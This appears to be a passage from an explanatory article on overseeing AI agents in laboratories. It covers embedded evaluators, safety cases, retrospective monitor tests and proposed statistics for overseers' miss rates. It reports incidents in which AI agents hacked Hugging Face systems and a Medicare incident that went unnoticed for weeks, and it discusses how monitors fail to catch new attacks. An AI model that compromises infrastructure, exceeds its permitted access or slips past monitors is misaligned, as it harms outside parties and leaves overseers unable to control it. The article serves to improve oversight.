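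On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see warning signs as they appear, whereas outside reviewers usually arrive after an incident and depend on what the company gives them. When OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore could not assess the signals from earlier weeks. Whether embedded evaluators do better will depend on their access and on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

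OpenAI has also called for developers to prepare a safety case before a training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Waymo already prepares one before it releases a new version of its driving system for use without a human driver. Its experience suggests that the method is useful but limited. Waymo can check its argument against crash data from hundreds of millions of miles, and the data mostly support it, but the process didn't prevent the school bus failures. A laboratory that writes a safety case for a training run has no comparable record to check it against.

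OpenAI has reported that, in its tests, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is encouraging for people who use that product, but it is weaker evidence about agents inside the laboratory, which often run without those settings. The number of harmful attempts that remain also depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If a model attempted something harmful in 1 run in 100, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 in 10,000, and a company that carried out a million runs would still have about 100 attempts to catch.

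OpenAI also ran its automatic review system on records from the Hugging Face incident to see what it would have flagged. Such retrospective tests are worth doing because a monitor that misses a known attack is inadequate. But engineers who know how an attack unfolded can adjust a monitor until it detects that attack, and the next one may look different. A better test would plant new incidents in ordinary work without telling the monitoring staff, and record how long the staff take to respond.

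None of these figures shows whether incidents have become rarer or shorter since the changes. To measure that, a company would need to record its agents' hours of work, the incidents in those hours and the time it took to notice each one, then compare the results before and after. It would also have to account for the new monitoring, because better monitoring finds more incidents and the count could rise in the first few months even if the agents were behaving better.

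### The interventions nobody reports

These incidents are a biased sample of what overseers do, because published incidents almost all involve failed oversight. When a reviewer stops an agent before it contacts an outside system, no one outside the company is affected and there is usually no report. A failure is more likely to be published because it may harm someone and lead to news coverage and a technical analysis.

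The public knows roughly how many dangerous actions overseers miss, but not how many they stop, and this could have an enormous effect on estimates of their miss rate. If overseers miss m dangerous actions and stop c, their miss rate is m ÷ (m + c). Suppose there were ten misses, all reported in the news. The miss rate is 50 per cent if the overseers stopped ten other dangerous actions, but 1 per cent, which is rather good, if they stopped 990.

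The number of misses, m, may also be uncertain. OpenAI found out about the Medicare incident weeks later, so there could be other incidents that no company has discovered. If ten more misses remain hidden, the miss rate rises from 50 to 67 per cent in the first case and from 1 to 2 per cent in the second. The estimated miss rate is too high when successes go unpublished and too low when failures go undiscovered. In the second case, counting the unpublished successes would change the estimate far more than counting the hidden misses, but no one outside the companies can tell which case is closer to the truth.

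Robotaxis have the same problem on a smaller scale. The NTSB's report describes one wrong answer from a remote agent. Waymo's cars give more than 400,000 rides a week, and its remote staff may have given thousands of correct answers in the week of that error. Without the total number of answers, nobody can calculate an error rate. The crash record still shows how the system as a whole performs, because it includes crashes regardless of whether the remote staff did well.

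Laboratories could publish the missing numbers without describing any security weakness. A quarterly table could give the hours that agents worked, the alerts they triggered, how many of those were real, how many harmful actions staff or software stopped, and the median time from the start of an event to its detection. OpenAI's sample of Codex actions is a step towards this, but it leaves out how many of the refusals prevented harm. Laboratories would also have to agree on what counts as a stopped incident, because one that counted every blocked web request could report 5,000 successful interventions.

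Self-reported successes would still need an outside check, since a company has as much reason to exaggerate c as to understate m. Embedded evaluators could sample the claimed interventions and judge whether each one prevented harm. They could also plant their own test cases, as the retailer's supervisor does with faulty refunds, to get a miss rate that doesn't depend on what the company discloses.
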